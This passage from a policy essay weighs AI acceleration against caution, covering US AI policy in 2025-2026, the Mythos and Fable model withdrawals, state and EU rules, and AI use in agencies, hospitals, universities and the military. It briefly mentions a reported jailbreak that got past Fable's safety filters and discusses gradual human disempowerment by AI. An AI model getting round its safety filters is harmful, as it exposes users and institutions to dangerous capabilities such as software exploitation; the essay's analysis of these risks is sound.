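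All three founders had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and that Besiroglu helped found. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor".

Barnett's moral case is a version of the break-even argument. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. Both judgements fit the arithmetic, since a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about seven points to break even. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would hardly reduce it. He doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and he would not impose certain harm on living people based on such a prediction.

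He also argues that Bostrom's 2003 reasoning applies to asteroids but not to AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone might build a civilisation of their own. In that case, humanity's death would still be a disaster for eight billion people, but the distant future would not be empty. If the machines are conscious, this is a good reply to someone who cares only about the total number of happy minds, but not to a parent who hopes to have human grandchildren.

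In October 2025 the founders made a different argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that somebody will inevitably build agents that replace human workers entirely, because such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

That choice implies that people can affect when automation arrives, and the moral case depends on this. If they couldn't, a pause would cause no deaths and Mechanize's work would prevent none. If a company can bring automation forward by a year, we have to ask whether people could also delay it.

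The founders could reply that speeding up is easier than slowing down, because one company can make progress alone, while a slowdown fails if a few capable rivals refuse to join. But if competitors would quickly replace any company that held back, they would probably have built similar training environments without Mechanize, so its founding would bring the benefits forward by only a little.

Whether people adopt a machine depends on more than its usefulness. A country could require a human judge to pass every prison sentence, even after a model had become more consistent than any judge. Trials might be slower as a result, but the country could still consider the rule worthwhile. Competition would put pressure on such a rule in an export industry, but much less in a court, because no foreign rival can take its cases. Even where full automation arrives, people will still have to decide who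 owns the machines and how everyone else gets an income. So there is still much to advocate, though less of it concerns whether the technology should exist.

### When change outruns institutions

The break-even calculation counts every year equally, whether change is fast or slow, but the same change can do more harm when it happens quickly. Suppose AI displaces five million workers and employers can retrain and hire one million of them a year. If the losses are spread evenly over five years, everyone finds new work within a year. If they all come in the first year, four million people are still out of work at the end of it, three million a year later, then two million, then one million. That adds ten million person-years of unemployment for the same number of lost jobs.

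*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI research sped itself up. It defines this acceleration as self-sustaining if AI's abilities improve ever faster without any growth in the number of researchers or computers. The paper roughly estimates that this would happen if each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive.

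To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's models over a period in which scores rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, an average gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. But the effect has been growing and 9% is only an average, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

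They suggest that the costs of moving workers between industries may rise with the speed of change, as some economists think happened when Chinese imports grew rapidly in the 2000s. Regulators, courts and democratic procedures might also fall behind. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law and developers release a new generation of models every six months, the law will be four generations out of date when it takes effect. Land expected institutions to lose control in this way and saw no reason to prevent it.

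Cunningham and colleagues also warn that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. A president with much better AI than parliament, the courts or the press might need only a few months to weaken them. Slower development would give those institutions time to obtain similar systems. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for caution applies particularly well to this danger, because a country can retrain workers after a mistake more easily than it can restore an independent court.

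Acceleration might bring cures later than other advances. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to start in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and to reach messier fields later. Medicine depends on trials in living patients, so AI might transform cyberattacks years before it made much difference to the death rate. During those years, people would face many of the dangers of acceleration but gain few of the extra years of life that are the strongest argument for it.

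## January 2025 to August 2026: acceleration as United States policy

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". But in June 2026 his administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit one of its models to a small group of customers.

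### What changed for agencies and states

In the January order, which changed nothing for the states, Trump told federal agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and the president's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

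Vice-President JD Vance promoted the policy at a summit in Paris in February. He told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and he criticised Europe's rules as excessive. The United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to test models, mainly for dangers to national security.

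Congress then considered barring the states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing this moratorium in May 2025, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost. But several Republicans did object to it, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who feared it would block state laws that protect children and musicians.

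The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, together with three executive orders. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump used the orders to clear the way for data centres, oppose "woke AI" and promote exports of American systems. Under the plan, agencies would consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money, so states with strict rules could lose funding. Alongside its deregulatory measures, the plan gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

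In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that he also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found too burdensome, and raised the possibility of using federal grants to put pressure on states. But an executive order can't override a state law. Doing so, known as preemption, generally requires an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorised an agency to make. States therefore kept their laws but faced lawsuits and the loss of grants. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page list of recommendations for a national law. *Understanding America’s AI Action Plan, Part II* (Tree of Woe, 2026) described the list as a request to make the AI Action Plan permanent.

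Accelerationists have a good argument for a single national standard, because a startup with ten employees can't easily follow fifty different laws. But the moratorium included no national standard to replace the state laws. Verdon's case for variety also favors state laws. If central officials know too little to write good rules for a whole country, it makes sense to let California and Texas try different ones and compare the results.

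### What winning against China would mean

The main argument for acceleration was that China would otherwise win. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, built the policy on moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China as the overriding threat, ahead of any catastrophe AI itself might cause.

People who say this rarely define winning. It could mean selling AI to most of the world, having the better-equipped army, or building superintelligence first. A country that wants foreign customers may gain from safety rules that make its products easier to trust. Early access to new models helps an army, so a government that cares most about military strength has a reason to want developers to share them before release. Being first to superintelligence matters most if the winner can keep its lead permanently.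 If MIRI is right that nobody could control such a system, being first would give the winner no advantage.

It also matters how much a rule slows the leader. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and must wait 30 days before each release. Customers would see a lead of five months, and it would not shrink again with the next model as long as the developers kept training during the wait. A 90-day wait would cut the lead to three months, which is a serious loss. The losses would accumulate only if the wait also delayed research, for example because a company needed revenue from the release to fund its next model, or if reviewers fell behind. A backlog is a real possibility. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, cite a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, and they doubt that CAISI has the staff to review so many.

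Chinese developers also have to wait for official approval. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, notes that China's government can veto the AI products its citizens use. The institute cites this to warn against copying Beijing, but it also means the United States isn't competing with an unregulated rival.

Export controls on chips are the main way the United States tries to slow China down. Like MIRI's off switch, they rest on the premise that frontier AI depends on a scarce kind of chip. They also assume that China can't make or smuggle enough of these chips, and that American manufacturers can afford to lose the sales. Some evidence supports the first two assumptions. In 2024 the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Yet DeepSeek came close to the best American models a few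 months later, so the controls may have delayed Chinese developers without stopping them.

Biden's last version of the export controls, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, divided countries into three tiers. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule banned exports of advanced chips to countries such as China and Russia, and for the first time restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

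Supporters of these sales argue that China will otherwise build its own chip industry, and that the United States gains if Chinese companies depend on American hardware. This view is coherent if winning the race means market share, but selling a rival the chips to train its models probably gives away more of a lead in model capability than a 30-day review would. The government has not decided which kind of lead it wants, since it treats the race as an emergency when someone proposes safety tests but as a business opportunity when someone wants to sell chips.

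### Mythos and the order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic delayed a general release and first gave the model to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could prepare their defences. Cunningham and colleagues had expected AI to advance fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and breaking into a computer is one of them. Basu calls Mythos the first serious challenge to Sacks's doctrine.

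The White House drafted an order under which developers could give the government up to 90 days' access to a model before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that Sacks had telephoned him that morning and passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead."

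Some of Trump's supporters disagreed with Sacks. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had asked Trump to make testing mandatory. A faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted the order signed.

On 2 June Trump signed a version with the period cut to 30 days, without a ceremony. Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computers. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public could wait longer than 30 days because these partners get the model first, though people often describe the period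 as 30 days before public release. Trump also stated in the order that it did not authorise mandatory licences, clearances or permits for new models.

Observers disagreed about whether the order was a victory for accelerationists. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argued that accelerationists were still in charge, because sharing was voluntary and most of the big developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the order a significant loss for Sacks and his allies and predicted that officials would use it to build a licensing system. Both readings were reasonable, but ten days later the Commerce Department made the order's text much less important.

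### Two models withdrawn and a third held back

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had more safety filters and was open to the public. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

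Officials feared a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's filters. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the evidence as verbal and the technique as little more than asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. According to the company, other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also said that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to all developers would stop almost all new releases.

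Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the government published nothing to contradict it. Officials had some reason to worry, since Anthropic itself considered Mythos too dangerous for general use and only Fable's filters kept the public from the same abilities. But if a narrow failure of those filters justified a withdrawal, the government needed to explain why this failure was worse than those of other companies' models.

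The legal basis also looks weak. American law can treat showing restricted technology to a foreigner as exporting it, even inside the country. But according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the possibility that a foreigner might one day obtain a dangerous answer is not a "release" of technology under the Commerce Department's own earlier interpretation. The department might instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but a year earlier Trump's officials had rescinded the rule that included the category for model weights.

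The ban was an odd way to compete with China. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), the analyst Chris McGuire pointed out that the ban kept Canadians from using American models while loopholes still let the chips used to train such models go to China.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give the government future models before release, assign research teams to its concerns, and work with other companies on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. (Safety researchers mean something else by the word.)

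Meanwhile OpenAI had been ready to launch GPT-5.6. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news". According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default but was the best way to reach a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

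Fable was unavailable for about 19 days and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval, both less than the 30 days in the order. The length of the delays was a smaller problem for the companies than being unable to predict them, and Anthropic's customers lost access to a product they were already using.

### Licensing in practice

The fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier AI is Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Conner argues that the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it, all without a law from Congress. Companies cooperate because they saw what happened to Anthropic.

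By then officials had finished the framework that Trump's order required. They wouldn't publish it, although only its tests and thresholds are classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September the campaign group Protect Democracy announced that it was suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner (2026) again called the system de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for Lawfare. He noted that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether participating developers could share models with foreign governments.

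Administration officials, however, call the framework voluntary. They justified the June ban as a response to a specific danger and withdrew the ban once Anthropic had addressed that danger. White House spokesman Kush Desai told Axios that Trump listens to many experts and that his openness to technology leaders has widened America's lead.

The disclaimer in the June order doesn't settle the matter, because Trump gave up no power by promising not to create a licensing requirement. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. The government's response when a company refused is better evidence. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, officials first tried to get Anthropic to pause its release and sent the letter when that failed. Two weeks later, the government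 made its request to OpenAI, which agreed.

That makes "licensing in practice" a fair description of June and July 2026. Whether it describes the framework is less certain, because outsiders can't tell what happens to a company that stays out of it. The system also has a large gap. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. The exemption pleases accelerationists and spares small developers, but open models are the hardest for a government to recall, since anyone may already have downloaded a copy.

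Under the American system of 2026, a developer may know neither the standard nor the official responsible, whereas a company refused an ordinary licence can usually learn why and appeal. Conner imagines the White House giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing the Democrats. He has no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules nobody outside the government could find out. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even if the June ban was entirely about security, Anthropic had reason to suspect that it was retaliation.

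### Whether deregulation caused it

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned of this outcome on 26 May, 17 days before the ban. They argued that stopping a mild, voluntary order would not keep the government out of AI, and that officials with no settled procedure would improvise when a dangerous model appeared. Saif Khan, who advised Biden's administration on technology, told Politico afterwards that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired experts or prepared, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models, PYMNTS reported.

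The same complaint came from the right. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) argues that nobody in the United States can reliably measure how dangerous a frontier model is, and that the government has no settled procedure or dedicated body for responding. This slightly overstates the problem, because CAISI does test models.

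Anthropic says it tested the filters with the American government and others for weeks before Fable's launch. If so, officials had enough access to the model but lacked both an agreed rule about which test results should block a release and a public procedure for applying it.

But Biden's order would not have supplied that rule either, because it required developers to report their tests without giving anyone the power to stop a release. His export rule might not have fit the case any better, since it covered model weights, which Fable's customers never receive. A Democratic president facing Mythos might also have improvised, and Conner accepts that another administration could have taken similar action.

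The government probably intervened because of the new capabilities, but the lack of rules explains much of how it did so. Almost any government would react to a public tool that could break into its computers. This one sent an unexplained letter on a Friday evening, but Congress could have passed a law in 2025 that named the dangerous capabilities, set a deadline for review and let companies appeal to a court. Accelerationists opposed rules because they feared officials would have too much discretion, but officials had more discretion without rules. Anthropic, whose models the government withdrew, still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

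### California, New York and the European Union

States and the EU kept writing formal rules while the federal government improvised. California's SB 53, the narrower successor to the bill Newsom vetoed, took effect in January 2026. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The original New York bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban.

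The EU's AI Act covers far more than frontier models. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, school exams and decisions about benefits, were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, so the table compares those with the two state laws.

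| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU rules for the largest general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status in December 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Main targets** | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train | Much the same | Models that took more than 10^25 operations to train |
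| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test for and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents |
| **Power to stop a release** | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

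The EU therefore openly holds the power that the US government used in June, and companies can challenge the EU's decisions in court. The EU also delayed the rules that critical scholars care about most, those for job applicants and benefit claimants, but kept the rules closest to safety advocates' concerns.

The two American laws give companies considerable discretion. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. In February 2026, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. She told Dispatches that the company was "just testing the law", and she wanted California's attorney general to investigate. OpenAI said it had complied. An outsider could make this accusation only because OpenAI had to publish its framework, and nobody can make a similar one using the White House's framework.

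Developers disagree about whether Washington should override these laws. OpenAI proposes that Congress copy the rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law, and then preempt the states. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". Companies would have one set of rules, and safety advocates would keep roughly what they have already won, but states could no longer add stricter rules as models improved. Congress had passed no such law by August 2026. Gao reports that Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour open models, object to early restrictions on the models themselves and warn that these would give a few closed developers a monopoly.

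## 2025–2026: AI inside agencies, universities, hospitals and armed forces

American laws on frontier AI apply to the companies that build the models. A hospital, university or army that buys one mostly decides for itself how to use it. Accelerationists expect institutions to gain by adopting AI early. Any gain depends on how well institutions can absorb a technology that takes over some of their thinking, and researchers have three rival theories about that.

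### Slow absorption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. It describes four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each stage can move only so fast, and the last is the slowest.

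Factory owners gained little from electricity at first. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had laid out their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI use in 2024 was similarly shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but people used it for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The company Epic sold hospitals a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it detected sepsis partly because a doctor already had. Narayanan and Kapoor think that failures like this keep hospitals cautious and that regulators reinforce the caution.

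If "AI as Normal Technology" is right, institutions have time to adapt, and more of people's work will consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it does it. The paper opposes having a person approve every decision, because someone who must approve hundreds a day soon approves them without checking. It favors audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading after a sudden fall in prices.

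In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan added evidence for the theory that over about two years AI agents became far more accurate on tests, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent handles 70% of benefit claims correctly and always succeeds with the same kinds, an office can give it those and keep the rest. But if it might fail on any claim, somebody has to check them all. Narayanan says the theory will hold unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

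The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, although the boldest set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis program, but its doctors can open ChatGPT today. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Hours of use can also understate AI's influence, because an official can get a bad tariff formula in a single session.

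This is a strong objection to the idea that institutions will have time to prepare, but a weaker one to the claim that the gains come slowly. If both sides are right, an agency could take on the risks of AI in a week and wait 20 years for most of the benefits.

### Erosion from within

Hartzog and Silbey think AI can damage an institution even when it works. Suppose a benefits office gives its routine claims to a model. The office then needs fewer junior staff, so ten years later it has few senior staff who learned the job by doing it. Someone still has to notice when circumstances have changed and update the model, but the people who could have done so have left or lost the skill.

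Officials also stop arguing about hard cases. When two of them disagreed, they used to take the case to a supervisor, who had to decide and answer for the result. Now the developer who set up the model has already made the choice, perhaps without realizing it. Staff who no longer consult one another also lose the trust that lets them disagree in good faith. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

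They argue that AI does harm whether it is right or wrong, because staff lose their skills when they can rely on it and somebody has to repair the damage when they can't. Both can happen, but whether the loss outweighs the benefit depends on how much skill disappears and what the public gains. Their claim that AI can only look backwards also fits a program trained once on old records better than a model that can look up current law.

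Andrew Perlman, another law professor, asks "relative to what?" in a reply whose abstract appears in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, with transparent deliberation and shared purpose. A tenant who waits two years for a court hearing gets little from the deliberation the court is supposed to provide, and a model that shortened the wait might make the court seem more legitimate to her. This is a good objection to calling AI a death sentence for institutions, but those with the worst backlogs also have the fewest people to spare for checking a model's work.

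### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry about institutions that run smoothly without people. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, where soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. They think this dependence may matter more than voting. It is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

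On their account, AI could gradually remove the dependence. As machines do more of the work, governments collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from wages, and the police and army need fewer people. Governments can then ignore the public with fewer consequences, so laws and spending drift away from what people want. This can happen without any AI system seizing power, even if each one does exactly what its operator asks. Governments that keep people in these roles may fall behind rivals that don't.

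Suppose a state spends $10,000 on a child's schooling and later collects $15,000 more in tax because she earns more. The school pays for itself, so even a selfish government would keep it open. If AI does most of the work and schooling adds only $1,000 to her taxes, the school stays open only if voters insist on it or officials care about her.

Kulveit and colleagues' closest real example is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and so has less need to listen to its citizens. Norway is a counterexample, since it has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, which suggests that countries can protect themselves by acting early. But Norway still needs Norwegians to do most of its work and serve in its army, so its experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

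Obvious remedies, such as the basic income that left accelerationists want, can backfire. A basic income would protect people who lost their wages, but it would also make them depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They want to measure it first, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

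*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. That assumption has held up well so far. The scenarios also assume that governments will replace people wherever a machine is better, which is a weaker assumption because voters can still forbid it while their votes count. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same loss of human control as Land did, but they regard it as an existential catastrophe.

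### The veterans' contracts

In early 2025 Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts with help from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has 170 hospitals, DOGE gave part of the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. ProPublica, which obtained his code, reported that he finished the first version of an AI tool for reviewing contracts on his second day.

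The tool sent roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract to older OpenAI models and asked whether the VA could do without the service. Lavingia's instructions exempted direct patient care. The models labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", including one for internet service, which a hospital needs. They also gave more than a thousand contracts a value of $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were already in public databases.

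The VA says it cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, while Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee counted 655. ProPublica found at least two dozen cancelled contracts that were on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. That overlap doesn't prove the label caused any cancellation. Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before the VA ended it, and the VA described several rounds of review by its own experts.

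Outsiders cannot judge how thorough those reviews were. In an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, staff had to justify a contract in 255 characters, and one remembered having only a few hours. A reviewer working under those conditions would be the rubber stamp that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The VA has 76,000 contracts and nearly 500,000 employees. At an hour per contract, about 430 people, or fewer than one employee in a thousand, could have read them all in a month of full-time work, although Lavingia said that people could not have reviewed so many in 30 days. VA employees would also have known what hospitals need, including internet access.

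In August 2026 Congress's auditors published *DOGE Wall of Receipts*, a review of the savings DOGE claimed across the government. DOGE reported saving $110 billion on contracts, grants and leases, but that total included $1.7 billion for a military health contract that nobody cancelled. The auditors did not examine the VA's contracts in detail, and DOGE did not answer their questions.

This case is evidence against the theory of slow absorption, because caution delayed an agency with hospitals by less than a week. It supports Hartzog and Silbey on expertise, since one engineer's instructions replaced the knowledge of people who ran the services. But people set the 30-day deadline and the 255-character limit. Officials in that much of a hurry could have made terrible cuts with a spreadsheet, and AI mainly made an unreasonable deadline look achievable.

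### Cancer screening and the nurses

The best evidence from hospitals is much more favourable. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to normal screening or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones, on which the software had marked suspicious areas.

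Hernström and colleagues reported the results in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in a control group of about the same size, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms barely rose. Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always good, and a later result in The Lancet is more important. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which doctors may have missed earlier, affected 1.55 women per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI group was no worse off.

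Doctors who use AI may still lose skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. The fall nonetheless fits what Hartzog and Silbey predict, and lost skill matters when the software fails. Hospitals could have doctors do some examinations without AI, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

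National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, objects mainly to a different kind of software, which some hospitals use to score how sick each patient is and help decide how many nurses a ward needs. In the union's 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses, 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI. Among nurses whose hospitals used these scores, about two-thirds said the scores did not match their own assessments. The union did not survey a random sample and has an interest in protecting nurses' jobs, so these figures don't show how often the software is wrong.

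The Swedish trial doesn't settle the nurses' objection, though, because its radiologists kept the final decision about every scan. If a program underrates how much care a nurse's patients need and her ward loses a colleague as a result, she can't reverse that by examining the patients more closely. She needs the power to demand more staff when her judgement and the score disagree, as the union proposes.

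### Chatbots on campus

In February 2025, California State University announced that it would give ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The contract cost about $17 million over 18 months, or roughly $32 per person. The university's best argument was equal access, because some students were already paying $20 a month for a better model than their classmates could afford. But the university was also cutting courses and jobs to balance its budget, so lecturers could reasonably ask what else the money could have bought.

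Later that year the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest and colleagues published *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. They argue that universities have let companies introduce these products without demanding the evidence or debate they would expect for other claims. In their view this endangers independent research and students' ability to think and write. In an open letter a few months earlier, Guest and others had asked universities to ban AI in student assignments, just as they ban essay-writing services.

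Their reasoning is strong for a first-year essay, which is meant to teach the student, but weaker for a researcher who already knows how to write code and wants to finish an analysis quickly. Universities also have options besides buying or refusing a company's product. Hartzog and Silbey recall that commercial legal databases once offered law schools discounts if they trained students on their platforms, and that some schools responded by building free public databases. Few universities could train a frontier model, but several could share the work of running open models.

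STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried narrower rules for 2027. Its programme committee explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video.

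The committee is trying to protect human understanding without policing how people write. Its rules are easier to enforce than a ban, though an author could rehearse a video about a proof she only half understands. The rules also create a lot of work for people. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. If every video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take about 280 hours. Still, the committee changed its procedures within a year, which is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor would lead us to expect.

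### Maven and the school at Minab

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. The system, supplied mainly by the software company Palantir, now combines many sources of intelligence and helps officers choose targets. In 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises could match a targeting unit of about 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

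The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published that November, reports that Maven helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The cause of the strike has not been publicly established. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

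Outdated intelligence could have caused the deaths without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners relied on old maps and databases. But Maven may not have left people enough time to catch such an error. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a team needed half an hour to check each target, it would take 21 teams working around the clock to check them all. A military that had used AI to replace 2,000 people with 20 wouldn't have those teams, so a human could make the final decision on every target without having time to check it properly.

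Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their theory because much of it is secret and armies compete differently from companies. Kulveit and colleagues' theory applies more directly. When an attack needs thousands of people, many of them have a chance to object or refuse, and most of those chances disappear when it needs only a few dozen.

### What each side would have them do

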